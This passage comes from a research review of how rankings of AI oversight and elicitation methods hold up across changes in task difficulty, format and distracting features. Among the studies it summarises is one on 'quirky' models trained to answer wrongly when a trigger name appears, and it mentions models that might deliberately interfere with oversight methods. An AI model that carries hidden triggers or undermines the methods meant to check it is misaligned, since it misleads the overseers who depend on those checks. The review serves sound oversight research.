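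To measure how much each method adds, they subtract the baseline from the elicitation score:

differential elicitation = (accuracy after training on a different task − accuracy of the untrained model) / best accuracy after training on the target task

In the earlier example, a reward model trained on maths got 72% of history questions right when it could have reached 90%. If the untrained model gets 63% right, differential elicitation is (72 − 63) / 90, or 10%. A method scores below zero if it does worse than the untrained model.

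The table gives their results for LLaMA-30B. LoRA, the standard fine-tuning method, trains a small set of added weights. Mass Mean Shift, Linear Artificial Tomography (LAT), Contrastive Representation Arithmetic (CRA) and CCS look for a direction in the model's internal activations that separates good responses from bad. The second column gives accuracy when the training and test data come from the same source, and the others give differential elicitation.

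| Method | Same-source accuracy | Benchmark of 15 pairs | Extreme pairs | Probing pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mass Mean Shift | 86% | 12% | 7% | 14% |
| LAT, first prompt | 84% | 9% | 1% | 13% |
| CRA | 85% | 9% | 3% | 10% |
| LAT, second prompt | 80% | 4% | −3% | 11% |
| CCS | 53% | 4% | −20% | 16% |
| LoRA | 94% | 4% | 7% | 9% |
| Examples in the prompt | 61% | 1% | 2% | 0% |
| Prompt-tuning | 84% | −1% | −6% | 9% |
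| Random guessing | 50% | −1% | −24% | 8% |

Same-source accuracy, the figure a developer would normally have, is a poor guide to the other columns. LoRA has the highest, at 94%, but scores only 4% on the benchmark, while Mass Mean Shift has 86% and scores 12%. When Clymer and colleagues trained the methods on data from each test dataset itself, LoRA was the best method on 81% of the datasets and Mass Mean Shift on 13%. A developer who chose on that basis would usually have picked LoRA, which came joint fourth on the benchmark.

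Part of LoRA's fall comes from how Clymer and colleagues chose the benchmark's 15 pairs, which they selected partly because standard fine-tuning did badly on them. LoRA scored higher on the extreme and probing pairs (7% and 9%) than on the benchmark (4%). But its 9% on the probing pairs is hardly better than the 8% for random guessing, which scores above zero there because those pairs are designed to mislead the untrained model.

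Among the five methods that look for a direction in the activations, same-source accuracy predicts the benchmark order almost perfectly. Clymer and colleagues suggest that these methods differ mainly in how well they draw out the model's representations, and less in which ones they find. Image classifiers that kept their order also seemed to differ mainly in one general quality. A ranking may hold among similar methods but break down when it includes one that works differently, such as LoRA.

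The two right-hand columns allow a test of whether methods keep their order between extreme and probing pairs. Clymer and colleagues don't report a rank correlation, so the following calculation is not theirs. It leaves out random guessing and compares the eight remaining methods, which make 28 pairings. In 11 pairings both columns put the same method ahead, in 15 they disagree, and in two there is a tie in one column. With the formula for Kendall's tau given earlier:

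tau = (11 − 15) / 28 ≈ −0.14

The usual adjustment for ties makes it about −0.15. The best methods on one kind of change are generally not the best on the other.

The tau of −0.14 should be read cautiously because it comes from rounded averages without error bars, and many of the differences are only one or two points. Two unrelated rankings of eight methods typically give a tau about 0.3 above or below zero, so −0.14 is evidence against strong agreement but doesn't show that the order reverses. CCS also has a large influence on the result, because it comes last on extreme pairs and first on probing pairs, so all seven of its pairings with other methods disagree. Without it, 11 pairings agree and eight disagree, and tau is (11 − 8) / 21, or about 0.14. With or without CCS, the methods' order on extreme pairs predicts very little about their order on probing pairs.

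No method consistently beat the others across individual benchmark pairs either. Even Mass Mean Shift did no better than chance, or only slightly better, on six of the 15 pairs.

The high correlations between models of different sizes, which supporters of proxies can cite, measure something else. For LoRA, they compare LLaMA-30B's accuracy on the 69 pairs with that of smaller models:

| Smaller model | Correlation with LLaMA-30B |
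|---|---|
| OpenLLaMA-3B | 0.74 |
| LLaMA-7B | 0.90 |
| LLaMA-13B | 0.95 |

In the decomposition of scores, these correlations reflect the task effect, which doesn't change the order of methods. They would be just as high if every method matched LoRA's accuracy on every pair, or if another method beat LoRA on half of them. They are useful for predicting where reward models will fail, but they don't show that methods keep their order.

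### Subject and format

The trust function (Uzunoğlu, Zhang and Khashabi, 2026, *Trust Functions*) is a newer method for weak-to-strong training that makes it possible to separate a change of subject from a change of format. The weak model, or teacher, labels a set of examples as usual. A small neural network, trained on a separate dataset with gold labels, then uses the teacher's internal activations to estimate how likely each label is to be correct. The strong model, or student, trains only on the labels with the highest estimates.

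Uzunoğlu and colleagues measured how well the estimates separate correct labels from incorrect ones using a score called AUC. This is the chance that a randomly chosen correct label gets a higher estimate than a randomly chosen incorrect one, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. They tested the network on multiple-choice questions after training it in three ways:

| Training data for the network | AUC |
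|---|---|
| Questions from the same dataset | 0.82 |
| A different dataset of multiple-choice questions | 0.92 |
| Chess puzzles | 0.56 |

The network's score rose on a new dataset, probably because the network had trained on MMLU, which supplied about 100,000 examples, while the individual datasets had roughly 1,000 to 10,000. When the network moved from chess to multiple choice, it did hardly better than guessing. Uzunoğlu and colleagues also tried training a general-purpose network on about a million examples of the teacher predicting the next word of a text, but it didn't transfer reliably to multiple choice either.

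Chess and multiple choice differ in subject as well as format, so the experiment doesn't prove that format is the cause. But the multiple-choice datasets differ in subject too, from school science to social situations, and the network handled those differences. Uzunoğlu and colleagues conclude that what the network learns is partly tied to the form of the task.

They compared the trust function with other ways of choosing labels in general knowledge, mathematics and chess. Each of the 20 comparisons below is one pairing of teacher and student. The counts, calculated from their published accuracies, show how often each way of choosing labels beat training on weak labels that were not selected by quality.

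| Way of choosing labels | General knowledge | Mathematics | Chess |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trust function | 8 of 8 | 4 of 4 | 8 of 8 |
| Probability the teacher gives its answer | 5 of 8, one tie | 2 of 4 | 7 of 8 |
| Confidence the teacher reports when asked | – | 0 of 4 | 4 of 8 |

The trust function always beats unfiltered labels, and it beats every other way of choosing labels in 18 of the 20 comparisons. The order of the other methods varies. Choosing labels by the teacher's probability clearly helps on chess, makes almost no difference on general knowledge and gives mixed results on mathematics. Choosing them by reported confidence does worse than unfiltered labels in all four mathematics comparisons. On chess, it helps all three students of one teacher but hurts four of the five students of the other.

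Burns and colleagues found that choosing by confidence helps when the weak labels are bad. That would explain the chess results, where the teachers were right on only 7% and 28% of puzzles. It doesn't explain the mathematics results, where the teachers were right on 4% to 19% of problems and the method helped only half the time. The two studies also trained their students in different ways, so a rule about label quality may hold for one kind of training and not for another.

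A further test with different models changed a more important order, that of training on unfiltered labels and not training at all. In the main mathematics experiment, all the teachers and students were Qwen models, and even unfiltered labels raised one student's accuracy from about 19% to at least 26%. Other researchers had found that Qwen models can improve in this kind of training even when the rewards are meaningless, so Uzunoğlu and colleagues repeated the test with a Gemma teacher and a LLaMA student on easier problems. The student scored 45.8% with no training. It did worse after training on unfiltered labels (43.0%), labels chosen by the teacher's probability (41.3%) or labels chosen by reported confidence (44.2%). With the trust function it scored 51.1%, close to the 51.7% it reached with gold labels.

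One older result did hold up with new models. Uzunoğlu and colleagues tried a version of bootstrapping on chess, making each student the teacher of the next, and it again beat training in a single step. The gains were 0.5 to 3.1 points with unfiltered labels and 1.5 to 4.1 points with the trust function. They tried this only on chess, so we can't tell from it whether bootstrapping does any better on language tasks than it did in 2023.

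### Methods with extra information

In the comparisons that held in these experiments, the winning method had more information, and this advantage didn't depend much on the subject. Debate beat consultancy with assigned sides, and judges in a debate hear both cases. Judges did better reading the article than judging a debate about it, and the article contains everything the debaters can quote. The trust function beat choosing by confidence, and it learns from thousands of gold labels that the other methods don't use.

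The order was much less stable when the competing methods had roughly the same information. This was the case when debate was compared with the judge answering alone and nothing was hidden from the judge, and for most of the methods that Clymer and colleagues compared, which all learn from the same training data. When no method has a built-in advantage, the difference between methods is small, and how well each one suits the particular task can easily outweigh it. The confidence term is a partial exception. It beat plain training on most language datasets using the same weak labels, but only when the student was much stronger than its supervisor.

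This pattern is an interpretation of a few experiments, and researchers may have put more effort into the methods they invented than into the ones they compared them with. If the interpretation is right, the most stable rankings are the hardest to use on uncheckable tasks, because the winner's advantage may not exist there. For example, a trust function needs a dataset with gold labels in the same format as the target task. If a developer only has labels in another format, the 18 comparisons that the trust function won are less relevant than the test in which it was trained on chess and scored 0.56 on multiple choice.

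## Does the order hold when tasks get harder?

Researchers who study transfer between tasks most often vary difficulty, because it comes in steps and people can still supply gold labels at each one. School science questions have grade levels, and MATH, a benchmark of competition problems, has five levels. An experimenter can train a model on the lower levels and test it on each higher one. Difficulty also seems close to the real problem, since many tasks become uncheckable when they get too hard for the people checking them. Clymer and colleagues included some harder test sets among their 69 pairs, but most of the evidence comes from experiments designed around difficulty.

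### Easy labels for hard questions

Hase and colleagues produced the best-known result in 2024 with Llama-2 70B, which is now several generations old, so their numbers are mainly of historical interest. They used seven measures of difficulty. Six reflect what people find hard: school grade, an expert's rating, the kind of thinking required, question length, answer length and the number of reasoning steps. The seventh is how badly smaller models predict the answer. They gave the model either easy or hard examples and tested it on hard questions. The share is the gain from easy examples divided by the gain from hard ones, so a share of 1 means that both helped equally. The table shows the results when the model saw eight or ten examples in its prompt.

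| Dataset | Easy examples | Hard test questions | Share recovered (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC, school science | Grades 3–5 | Grade 8 | 0.96 ± 0.10 |
| ARC, school science | Experts' lowest difficulty rating | Experts' highest rating | 0.98 ± 0.36 |
| ARC, school science | Recall and understanding | Analysis and evaluation | 1.00 ± 0.20 |
| MMLU, science and maths | High school | College | 0.97 ± 0.59 |
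| StrategyQA, trivia | 1–2 facts to combine | 4–5 facts | 0.72 ± 0.93 |
| GSM8K, maths word problems | 2–3 steps | 6–11 steps | 0.79 ± 0.60 |

The shares are high, but several of the intervals are too wide to be informative. For StrategyQA the interval runs from below zero to well above 1. The share is a ratio of two small differences, so a little noise can change it a lot. On MMLU as a whole, for example, adding examples raised accuracy only from 48% to 57%. The share also fell when the gap in difficulty between the examples and the questions was larger. On college questions it was 74% with 8th-grade examples and 57% with 3rd-grade examples.

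Hase and colleagues compared two sources of training data, easy labels and hard labels, rather than oversight methods. Even a share of exactly 1 on every dataset would show that a developer who can't get hard labels loses little by using easy ones, but not that the oversight method that does best on easy questions also does best on hard ones.

Even the order of the two label sources depended on how much the labels cost and how often they were wrong. When Hase and colleagues assumed that a hard label costs twice as much as an easy one, easy labels gave better results on hard questions more often than not for the same money. On MMLU, easy labels were also the better choice when hard labels were wrong twice as often as easy ones and at least 10% of the easy labels were wrong.

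Later work is less encouraging about easy labels. Kordi, Nayak and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Generalization Across Difficulty Levels*, measured difficulty by what language models get wrong. They took the published results of more than 4,000 models on each of six benchmarks and applied item response theory, a method from educational testing. It gives each model an ability and each question a difficulty, chosen to fit the results as well as possible under this rule:

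P(correct) = 1 / (1 + e^−(ability − difficulty))

A model whose ability equals a question's difficulty has a 50% chance of answering correctly, and a model two units above it has an 88% chance. Kordi and colleagues sorted each benchmark into ten equal groups by difficulty, fine-tuned seven models on one group at a time, and tested them on the others. Training helped most on groups of similar difficulty and less as the gap grew, and it sometimes left a model worse than before. On MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, models trained on the easiest tenth did well on nearby groups, but their performance fell quickly from about the middle of the scale.

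Part of the disagreement with Hase and colleagues may come from the training. Kordi and colleagues adjusted every weight in fairly small models, and on some benchmarks one group has only about a hundred questions. A model can easily overfit when trained on so few, whereas putting ten examples in a prompt doesn't change its weights. The definition of difficulty also matters. Kordi and colleagues found that most human measures of difficulty barely correlate with difficulty for models. The highest correlation was 0.56, for answer length on MATH, while on MMLU-Pro longer answers went with slightly easier questions (−0.28).

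How hard a task is for people determines whether they can label it reliably, and how hard it is for the model determines whether the model has the ability that the labels are meant to elicit. The results of Hase and colleagues are the better guide when a task is hard for people but easy for the model, and those of Kordi and colleagues are probably better when it is hard for both. A developer may not know which case applies to a task nobody can check.

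Reinforcement learning doesn't clearly solve the problem. *Rethinking RL Evaluation* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) trained separate models on each of the five MATH levels. Models trained on hard levels did well on easier ones, but models trained on easy levels struggled on harder ones. Their average scores across all five levels were nearly identical, which hid this difference. A leaderboard of oversight methods that reported only averages could also hide changes in the methods' order between difficulty levels. *Every Coin Has Two Sides* (2026) studied a technique in which a student model learns from a stronger teacher's predictions on the student's own answers. Training only on very easy or only on very hard maths problems generally gave worse results than training on a mixture.

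### Comparing methods on easy and hard problems

*Easy-to-Hard Generalization*, also from 2024, comes closer to testing whether an order holds because it compares training methods. Zhiqing Sun and colleagues treated MATH levels 1 to 3 as easy and levels 4 and 5 as hard. Models could train on worked solutions to easy problems but only on the questions for hard ones. They used the solutions to easy problems to train an evaluator that judges whether each step of a solution is right.

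They then used the evaluator to choose among many attempts at the same problem. A vote weighted by the evaluator's scores beat a simple majority vote, and the advantage was larger on hard problems than on easy ones.

They also trained a 7-billion-parameter model further with several kinds of reinforcement learning. ReST-EM retrains a model on its own successful solutions. DPO trains it to prefer its better solutions to its worse ones, and PPO adjusts it to earn higher rewards. For the rows marked "all questions", they also trained the model on hard questions, where the evaluator provided the only reward. They started from two sets of worked solutions, PRM800K and MetaMath.

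| Method | PRM800K, easy | PRM800K, hard | MetaMath, easy | MetaMath, hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning on worked solutions | 28.2% | 12.2% | 44.1% | 14.9% |
| ReST-EM, easy questions | 33.2% | 12.6% | 50.4% | 14.5% |
| DPO, easy questions | 42.0% | 12.2% | 53.8% | 16.0% |
| DPO, all questions | – | – | 49.6% | 10.7% |
| PPO, easy questions | 42.0% | 14.1% | 50.8% | 15.3% |
| PPO, all questions | 45.4% | 14.9% | 53.8% | 16.0% |

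Kendall's tau between the easy and hard columns, calculated from these accuracies, is 0.6 for PRM800K and 0.67 for MetaMath, much higher than the −0.14 for the methods of Clymer and colleagues. PPO on all questions came first on both easy and hard problems, though it tied with DPO on MetaMath.

The gains didn't carry over to hard problems. With PRM800K, the best method led plain fine-tuning by 17.2 points on easy problems but only 2.7 on hard ones. With MetaMath, the lead fell from 9.7 points to 1.1. The test had about 260 hard problems, so a 2.7-point lead is about seven problems and could easily be chance. With MetaMath, DPO trained on all questions beat plain fine-tuning by 5.5 points on easy problems but lost to it by 4.2 on hard ones. Training on the hard questions may have hurt DPO because the evaluator was the only source of reward for them, but PPO with the same kind of reward didn't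 show this problem.

*MetaLint* (2025) found a similar difference between training methods in code linting, which means finding code that breaks style rules. The researchers trained models on rules that are easy to detect, then tested them on harder ones. Ordinary fine-tuning made one model worse on the hard rules and another slightly better. The researchers credit later preference training (DPO) for the transfer to hard rules, but say the model first needed fine-tuning to learn the output format.

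Mallen, Brumley and colleagues (2023), in *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models*, ranked seven kinds of probe. They trained models to answer wrongly whenever the name "Bob" appeared in the prompt, then fitted probes on easy questions without Bob and tested them on hard questions with him. The best probe, a logistic regression on pairs of opposite answers, recovered on average 75% of the gap between untruthful and truthful performance. It was also the best probe when difficulty didn't change, recovering 89%. But the best probe varied between datasets. After excluding two datasets with very noisy scores, the probe with the best average came first on only three of the other nine, and three different probes led on the remaining six.

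These experiments suggest that the training method or probe that does best on easy questions is a reasonable first choice for somewhat harder ones, at least on average. They don't include debate or AI-written critiques, where difficulty could matter in another way because the judge has to follow the argument.

### Which labels to buy

A ranking can also depend on a developer's budget. Mallen and Belrose (2024), in *Balancing Label Quantity and Quality for Scalable Elicitation*, compared weak labels from a small model with accurate labels. They assumed that an accurate label costs $1 and a weak one 10 cents, though accurate labels for the tasks they have in mind would cost far more. For each budget, they looked for the best method and the best mixture of labels, averaging over three datasets of questions about everyday situations.

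| Budget | Best method | Accuracy | Share of weak labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| $5 | Examples in the prompt | 58% | 100% |
| $17 | Fine-tuning, with two examples in the prompt | 63% | 100% |
| $65 | Fine-tuning, with two examples in the prompt | 75% | 100% |
| $257 | Fine-tuning, with accurate labels for the questions the model is least sure of | 79% | 90% |
| $1,025 | Fine-tuning, with two examples in the prompt | 84% | 30% |
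| $4,097 | Fine-tuning, with two examples in the prompt | 88% | 0% |

Weak labels work better on a small budget and accurate labels on a large one. In between, a mixture does best, because the model first learns from many weak labels and then gains more from a few accurate ones. The ranking of training methods changes less than the ranking of label sources. The lead of 79% over 77% at $257 is within the margin of error.

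The point at which the order reverses also depends on the model, because larger models needed fewer accurate labels. GPT-4o-mini, for example, reached 92% on MMLU with ten accurate labels, the fewest that OpenAI's fine-tuning service accepts, so Mallen and Belrose found no budget at which weak labels worked better for it.

Mallen and Belrose varied the budget, not the difficulty of the tasks. But accurate labels usually get more expensive as tasks get harder, so a fixed budget buys fewer of them, much as a smaller budget would. A comparison run on easy tasks could therefore favour a mix of weak and accurate labels that nobody can afford on hard ones. On an uncheckable task, accurate labels aren't available at any price, so a developer can only choose between ways of using weak labels and ways of using accurate labels from other tasks.

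### Spotting the questions a model can answer

If a strong model knows the answer to a question, training it on a weak supervisor's wrong label can only do harm. In *Selective Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, Lang, Huang and Li (2026) trained a classifier to estimate the probability that the strong model knows the answer. If the estimate is high, their method trains the model on its own answer; otherwise it uses the weak supervisor's label, adjusted somewhat towards the labels of similar questions. The method beat all six rivals in each of six comparisons, although its lead in one was only 0.06 points.

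The classifier learned from gold labels on ARC, so the method depends on whether its estimates hold up on other questions. Lang and colleagues measured this with AUC, where 0.5 is guessing:

| Test questions | Classifier trained on the same dataset | Classifier trained on ARC |
|---|---|---|
| SciQ, science | 0.92 | 0.89 |
| CosmosQA, everyday situations | 0.88 | 0.80 |
| BoolQ, reading | 0.85 | 0.79 |
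| WinoGrande, common sense | 0.73 | 0.64 |
| GSM8K, maths word problems | 0.69 | 0.48 |

The classifier transferred worst to WinoGrande and GSM8K, which are much harder for the model than ARC, and it did no better than guessing on GSM8K. Lang and colleagues describe the results as a degree of generalization across tasks and difficulties, which fits the top rows but overstates the bottom one. The answer format may also have contributed, because GSM8K problems require a calculated number while ARC questions are multiple choice. The trust function of Uzunoğlu and colleagues also failed when the format changed.

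All six of the method's wins came on SciQ, BoolQ and CosmosQA, where the classifier transferred well. The classifier is the method's main component, and it is weakest on WinoGrande and GSM8K. The paper does not compare the method with its rivals on those two datasets, so its rank there is unknown.

### Where the labels stop

The main objection to all this evidence is that someone had to write an answer key for every "hard" test set. College science questions, for example, are hard for most people but not for the people who write them. Mallen and colleagues say that experiments in domains where experts struggle aren't practical, because there would be no ground truth to measure progress against. Hase and colleagues likewise warn that their results may not extend to questions that no amount of human effort can label reliably, such as unsolved scientific questions. These experiments therefore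 only include tasks that experts can do, which leaves out the tasks nobody can check.

Some labels go beyond human skill. For example, a chess engine can score moves that no grandmaster understands, and a proof checker can verify a proof that no mathematician has read. But *Proof-Carrying Cognition* (2026) argues that checkers that are accurate, use few resources and are hard to fool exist only in formal domains such as proofs, running programs and games. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* points out that a proxy for research judgements would still need to be validated on the true task.

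Christiano's categories suggest that tasks nobody can check may differ from checkable ones in more than difficulty. On uncheckable tasks, the experts may all share the same mistake, and a method that works well on difficult but checkable questions could fail.

### Extrapolating from a trend

Defenders of proxies can reply that several levels of difficulty give more than a yes or no about transfer. If the gap between two methods changes steadily from level to level, a developer can project it slightly beyond the last level with labels. This could even reveal a coming change of order that the ranking itself doesn't show. In the invented example below, method A wins at all four levels that experts can label:

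| Difficulty level | A | B | A's lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 88% | 76% | 12 |
| 2 | 80% | 71% | 9 |
| 3 | 72% | 66% | 6 |
| 4 | 64% | 61% | 3 |
| 5 (forecast) | 56% | 56% | 0 |
| 6 (forecast) | 48% | 51% | −3 |

The ranking is the same at every labelled level, so a rank correlation between any two of them would be 1. But A loses 8 points per level and B only 5, so A's lead is:

lead = 15 − 3 × level

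A's lead over B reaches zero at level 5, and B should be ahead after that. If nobody can check tasks at level 6, a developer who looked only at the ranking would choose A, even though the trend favors B.

The forecast needs a lot of data. With roughly 1,000 questions per method at each level, each lead has a standard error of 2 points if the two methods' errors are unrelated. The lead could then plausibly be shrinking by about 1.2 to 4.8 points per level, and the crossing could come just after level 4 or as late as level 8 or 9. Outside ARC, the hard test sets of Hase and colleagues had between 333 and 603 questions.

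If the lead had halved at each level, from 12 to 6 to 3 to 1.5, it would keep shrinking but the methods would never swap places. This could happen if both were getting closer to random guessing. The choice between them would then hardly matter, because neither would be worth using.

One way to test the reply is to forecast the results at a level that does have labels, then check the forecast. Sun and colleagues didn't make such a forecast, but they published scores for programming problems at three levels that make one possible. One 34-billion-parameter model was trained on all three levels and wrote a single answer to each problem. The other was trained only on introductory problems, but an evaluator chose the best of its 16 attempts. The table shows the second model's lead in percentage points on two measures.

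| Measure | Introductory | Interview | Competition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average share of tests passed | 8.3 | 5.9 | −1.3 |
| Programs that passed every test | 8.0 | 5.7 | 1.0 |

If the three levels are evenly spaced, a straight line through the introductory and interview leads predicts a competition lead of about 3.5 points on both measures. The actual lead was smaller on both, and the order reversed on tests passed. There were only 100 competition problems, so chance may explain some of the shortfall. Still, the forecast would have made a developer too confident in the evaluator at the level where the evaluator had no labels to learn from.

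A straight line may also be the wrong model in principle. *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* (Engels, Baek and colleagues, 2025) models how skill at oversight games changes with an AI's general ability. Skill stays flat until the AI is able enough to play at all, rises steadily, then flattens again once the AI has mastered the game. Scores from a simple counting game followed this pattern. The paper varied the ability of the AIs, not the difficulty of the tasks, but making tasks harder for a fixed supervisor should have a similar effect. A supervisor on the rising part of the curve would lose skill steadily as tasks got harder, until it could no longer follow them at all. A method that relies on that supervisor could then lose its whole advantage at once, and the steady decline at easier levels would not show where that point lies.

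## Do values, long horizons and missing answers change the order?

An uncheckable task may differ in more than difficulty from the checkable task that stands in for it. The model may detect some other pattern in the data more easily than it detects truth, or the cases that matter may be rare. Some questions may have no settled answer. The judge may already believe the model, and the work may be too long for an automatic test to cover everything that matters. Researchers have studied most of these differences separately, usually comparing few methods.

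Canavan and colleagues made the widest comparison. They altered existing datasets to introduce the first three difficulties and tested a range of unsupervised and easy-to-hard methods on them. Most of the experiments used the 8-billion-parameter version of Meta's Llama 3.1. The researchers used the 70-billion-parameter version for the questions without a settled answer, and both versions for a test on security data. Each method gave every statement a truth score, which the researchers compared with gold labels.

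| Method | How it produces a truth score |
|---|---|
| Direct prompting | Asks the model whether the statement is true |
| Bootstrapped prompting | The model labels examples, then sees its own labels in the prompt as it labels more, for several rounds |
| CCS | Trains a probe to give a statement and its negation opposite, confident scores |
| PCA probe | Finds the direction along which the model's activations for "yes" and "no" differ most |
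| Easy-to-hard probe | Trains on labelled statements about which of two numbers is larger |

They didn't run ICM, but earlier work had found that bootstrapped prompting often gives labels of similar accuracy with much less compute. They also ran methods with access to gold labels, to show how much better a model could do with supervision.

All the probes read the model's activations at a single layer, and the researchers picked the layer where CCS did best on the unmodified maths data. A high rank for CCS on that data would partly reflect this choice. Nobody could choose a layer this way on a task without labels.

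### A pattern more prominent than truth

The first test used GSM8K, a set of school maths problems. The model had to choose the better of two solutions, one correct and one incorrect. The researchers then attached an irrelevant feature to one of them at random.

| Added feature | Effect on the accuracy of most methods |
|---|---|
| The prompt says a professor got the same answer | Fell by more than 10 points |
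| Extra exclamation marks, question marks and full stops | Stayed within 5 points |
| Past or future tense instead of present | Stayed within 2 points |

Most methods scored lower when the professor appeared, and much of this shared drop is a task effect in the decomposition of scores. Canavan and colleagues focus on how far the methods fell and don't calculate how well their ranking held.

The order clearly matters more on two datasets that already contained the distracting feature. The first, LIAR, contains political statements with unrelated labels for factual correctness and political leaning. When the prompt asked about political leaning, every method's answers followed it. When the prompt asked whether the statements were factually correct, the answers still followed political leaning more closely than factual correctness, except for ensembles of PCA probes, which combine the scores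 of many probes.

The second dataset, Civil Comments, contains readers' comments from news sites. When the prompt asked whether a comment was sexually explicit, nearly every method's answers matched the toxicity labels about as well as the explicitness labels, or better. The exception was bootstrapped prompting, which had followed political leaning on LIAR. The PCA ensembles had avoided the distraction on LIAR but didn't here.

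A developer who tested methods on LIAR would therefore have chosen PCA ensembles and been misled about the comments, even though both datasets contain the same kind of difficulty. The experiment used only the 8-billion-parameter model, and a more capable one might follow the prompt's question more closely. Still, a method that resists the distracting feature in a proxy may not resist a different one.

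### When nearly every example is harmless

PCA probes, like CCS, held up when every maths solution in the training set was wrong but did much worse when every solution was right. Direct prompting and the easy-to-hard probe don't use that training set, so its share of correct solutions can't affect them. The gap between the two groups of methods therefore depends on that share, which a developer wouldn't know on an uncheckable task.

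The security data came from records of computer activity, some safe and some malicious. A method had to rank the safe records above the malicious ones after training on a set that was 50%, 99% or 100% safe. The score was AUC.

| Model | Share of safe training examples | Easy-to-hard probe | Other methods |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70 billion parameters | 99% or 100% | 0.87 | None above 0.75 |
| 8 billion parameters | 50% | 0.67 | 0.75 for CCS |

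The easy-to-hard probe was clearly ahead with the larger model but behind CCS with the smaller one. The two rows differ in both the model and the balance of the training set. The probe didn't use that training set, so its rise from 0.67 to 0.87 must come from the larger model. A ranking obtained with a small model could therefore have ruled out the best method for a larger one.

The winning probe was trained only on statements about numbers. It probably won because its labels were balanced and correct, even though they had nothing to do with security. The same probe did no better than most others on LIAR, where the difficulty was a distracting pattern.

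*3 Challenges and 2 Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation* (2026), a shorter account of the work, reports that unsupervised methods scored poorly even on a balanced version of the security data. It attributes this to prominent features such as answer length. Real data may well combine several such difficulties, and a test that introduces them one at a time can't show which method handles the combination best.

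### Questions with no settled answer

For the third test, the researchers mixed solutions to maths problems with political claims about what ought to be the case, such as how the law should treat the right to bear arms. A good method would give correct solutions high truth scores, incorrect solutions low ones, and the political claims scores in between. They measured how well each method ranked the maths solutions, using AUC, and also how confident it was about maths compared with politics:

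relative confidence = ½ × Var(maths) / Var(all)

Var(all) = ½ × Var(maths) + ½ × Var(politics) + ¼ × (mean of maths − mean of politics)²

Var is the variance, a measure of how widely the truth scores spread. Suppose the maths scores have a variance of 1, the political scores have a variance of 0.25, and both have the same mean. Relative confidence is then 0.5 / 0.625, or 80%. If the two variances were equal, it would be 50%.

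Every unsupervised and easy-to-hard method scored below 60%, although some had an AUC above 0.8 on the maths. If the means are equal, a score below 60% implies that the political scores vary more than two-thirds as much as the maths scores. The methods were treating contested political claims much like facts. A probe trained with labels, and trained to give political claims a middling score, did better, which shows that the methods' results were not the best possible with this model.

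The methods failed in different ways. CCS partly learned to tell maths from politics, which has nothing to do with whether a statement is true. Bootstrapped prompting did well on the maths but ended up marking every politically liberal answer as correct. A ranking based on maths alone would put it above one of the ensembles, which was less accurate on the maths, and would not show its failure on political claims.

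Canavan and colleagues acknowledge that this mixture is artificial. A probe can easily separate maths solutions from political opinions, but answerable and unanswerable research questions might look alike. The mixture may have made the test harder for CCS than a realistic one would, but a realistic mixture could also make overconfidence harder to detect.

### Two attempted remedies

The researchers tried two ways of making the methods more robust. One was ensembling, which combines many probes in the hope that one of them detects truth even if the most prominent probe detects something else. The simplest version adds probes one at a time and reverses the scores of any probe that disagrees with the ensemble on more than half of the examples.

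The other remedy combines unsupervised and easy-to-hard methods. One version trains a single probe on the CCS loss for the hard examples and on correct labels for the easy ones. Another keeps many unsupervised probes but gives more weight to those that do well on the easy labelled examples. The unlabelled data should reveal which concepts are present in the hard task, and the easy labels should help exclude the wrong ones.

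Both remedies sometimes helped, as the PCA ensembles did on LIAR, but neither helped reliably across the datasets. If most probes have picked up political leaning, voting strengthens the wrong answer. Adjusting the probes so that each had equal influence made the ensembles worse on the maths problems with the professor. Cluster normalisation, which other researchers had designed to remove distracting features, made little difference to CCS or PCA on the same problems.

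Canavan and colleagues say their warning about benchmarks also applies to their own datasets. A method that handled all three difficulties could still face others on a real task. For example, they didn't test a model that deliberately interferes with the method. Better stress tests can expose bad methods, but good scores on all of them wouldn't show that the leading method is the right choice.

### Judgements about values

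Nobody seems to have ranked oversight methods by how well they help people make value judgements. The political test comes closest, but it only measures whether a method withholds confidence when there is no settled answer, not whether debate, say, leads a judge to a fairer decision than consultancy does. Toxicity is partly a matter of opinion, but the Civil Comments experiment treats the dataset's toxicity labels as the correct answers.

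There is some evidence that value-related subjects can change how much a method helps. In the experiment by Shi and colleagues, AI assistance was associated with a large gain on questions about bias and fairness and a large loss on fact-checking. But they chose datasets with accurate labels, so the bias and fairness questions largely had agreed answers. The comparison therefore provides little evidence about questions on which thoughtful people continue to disagree.

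In such cases, experimenters may lack a correct answer to score methods against, however much they spend on labels. Suppose half of a panel thinks a policy is fair and half thinks it is unfair. A method that moves everyone towards one side has increased agreement, but it has improved their judgement only if that side is right, and there may be no right side. Experimenters could score methods on related properties, such as whether judges understand both positions, but they would then need to argue separately that a ranking on those properties predicts the quality of the final judgement.

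### Judges who already know what the model thinks

Human judges may make systematic errors even on questions with settled answers. One possible source is confirmation bias, the tendency to favour information that supports what one already believes. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025), in *Confirmation bias*, studied people who knew that an AI system was usually but not always right. A judge who expects the system to be right may look for reasons to agree with it.

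In their first study, 192 people each answered four two-choice questions, on contract law, evidence law, medicine and the grammar of Lojban, an invented language. For each question, they gave an answer, discussed it with GPT-3.5, and could then change their answer. Half of them also read model-written arguments for both answers before the discussion. The researchers chose the questions so that the model's answer was right on three of the four.

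People's accuracy rose from 55% before the discussion to 71% after it, but following the model's answer every time would have given them 75%. The arguments for both sides had different effects depending on the measure:

| Measure | Discussion only | Both arguments, then discussion |
|---|---|---|
| Overall accuracy | 69% | 73%, no significant difference in improvement |
| Accuracy when the model was wrong | Lower | Higher (p < 0.001) |
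| Brier score, a penalty for misplaced confidence | 0.329 | 0.376, which is worse |

With the same participants and questions, a developer could rank the two methods in either order or call them equal. The advantage when the model was wrong is probably the most relevant to oversight, though it came from an exploratory analysis. The difference in Brier score may depend on how often the model was right. People who heard no opposing arguments deferred more confidently, which improves their score when the model is right 75% of the time.

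The second study gave people more time and a way to check the model's claims. Over several weeks, 106 freelancers each answered 48 questions. They saw GPT-4's answer, which was again right 75% of the time, then researched each question online for about 20 minutes. Half also received a list of questions, written by GPT-4, that they could investigate to check its answer.

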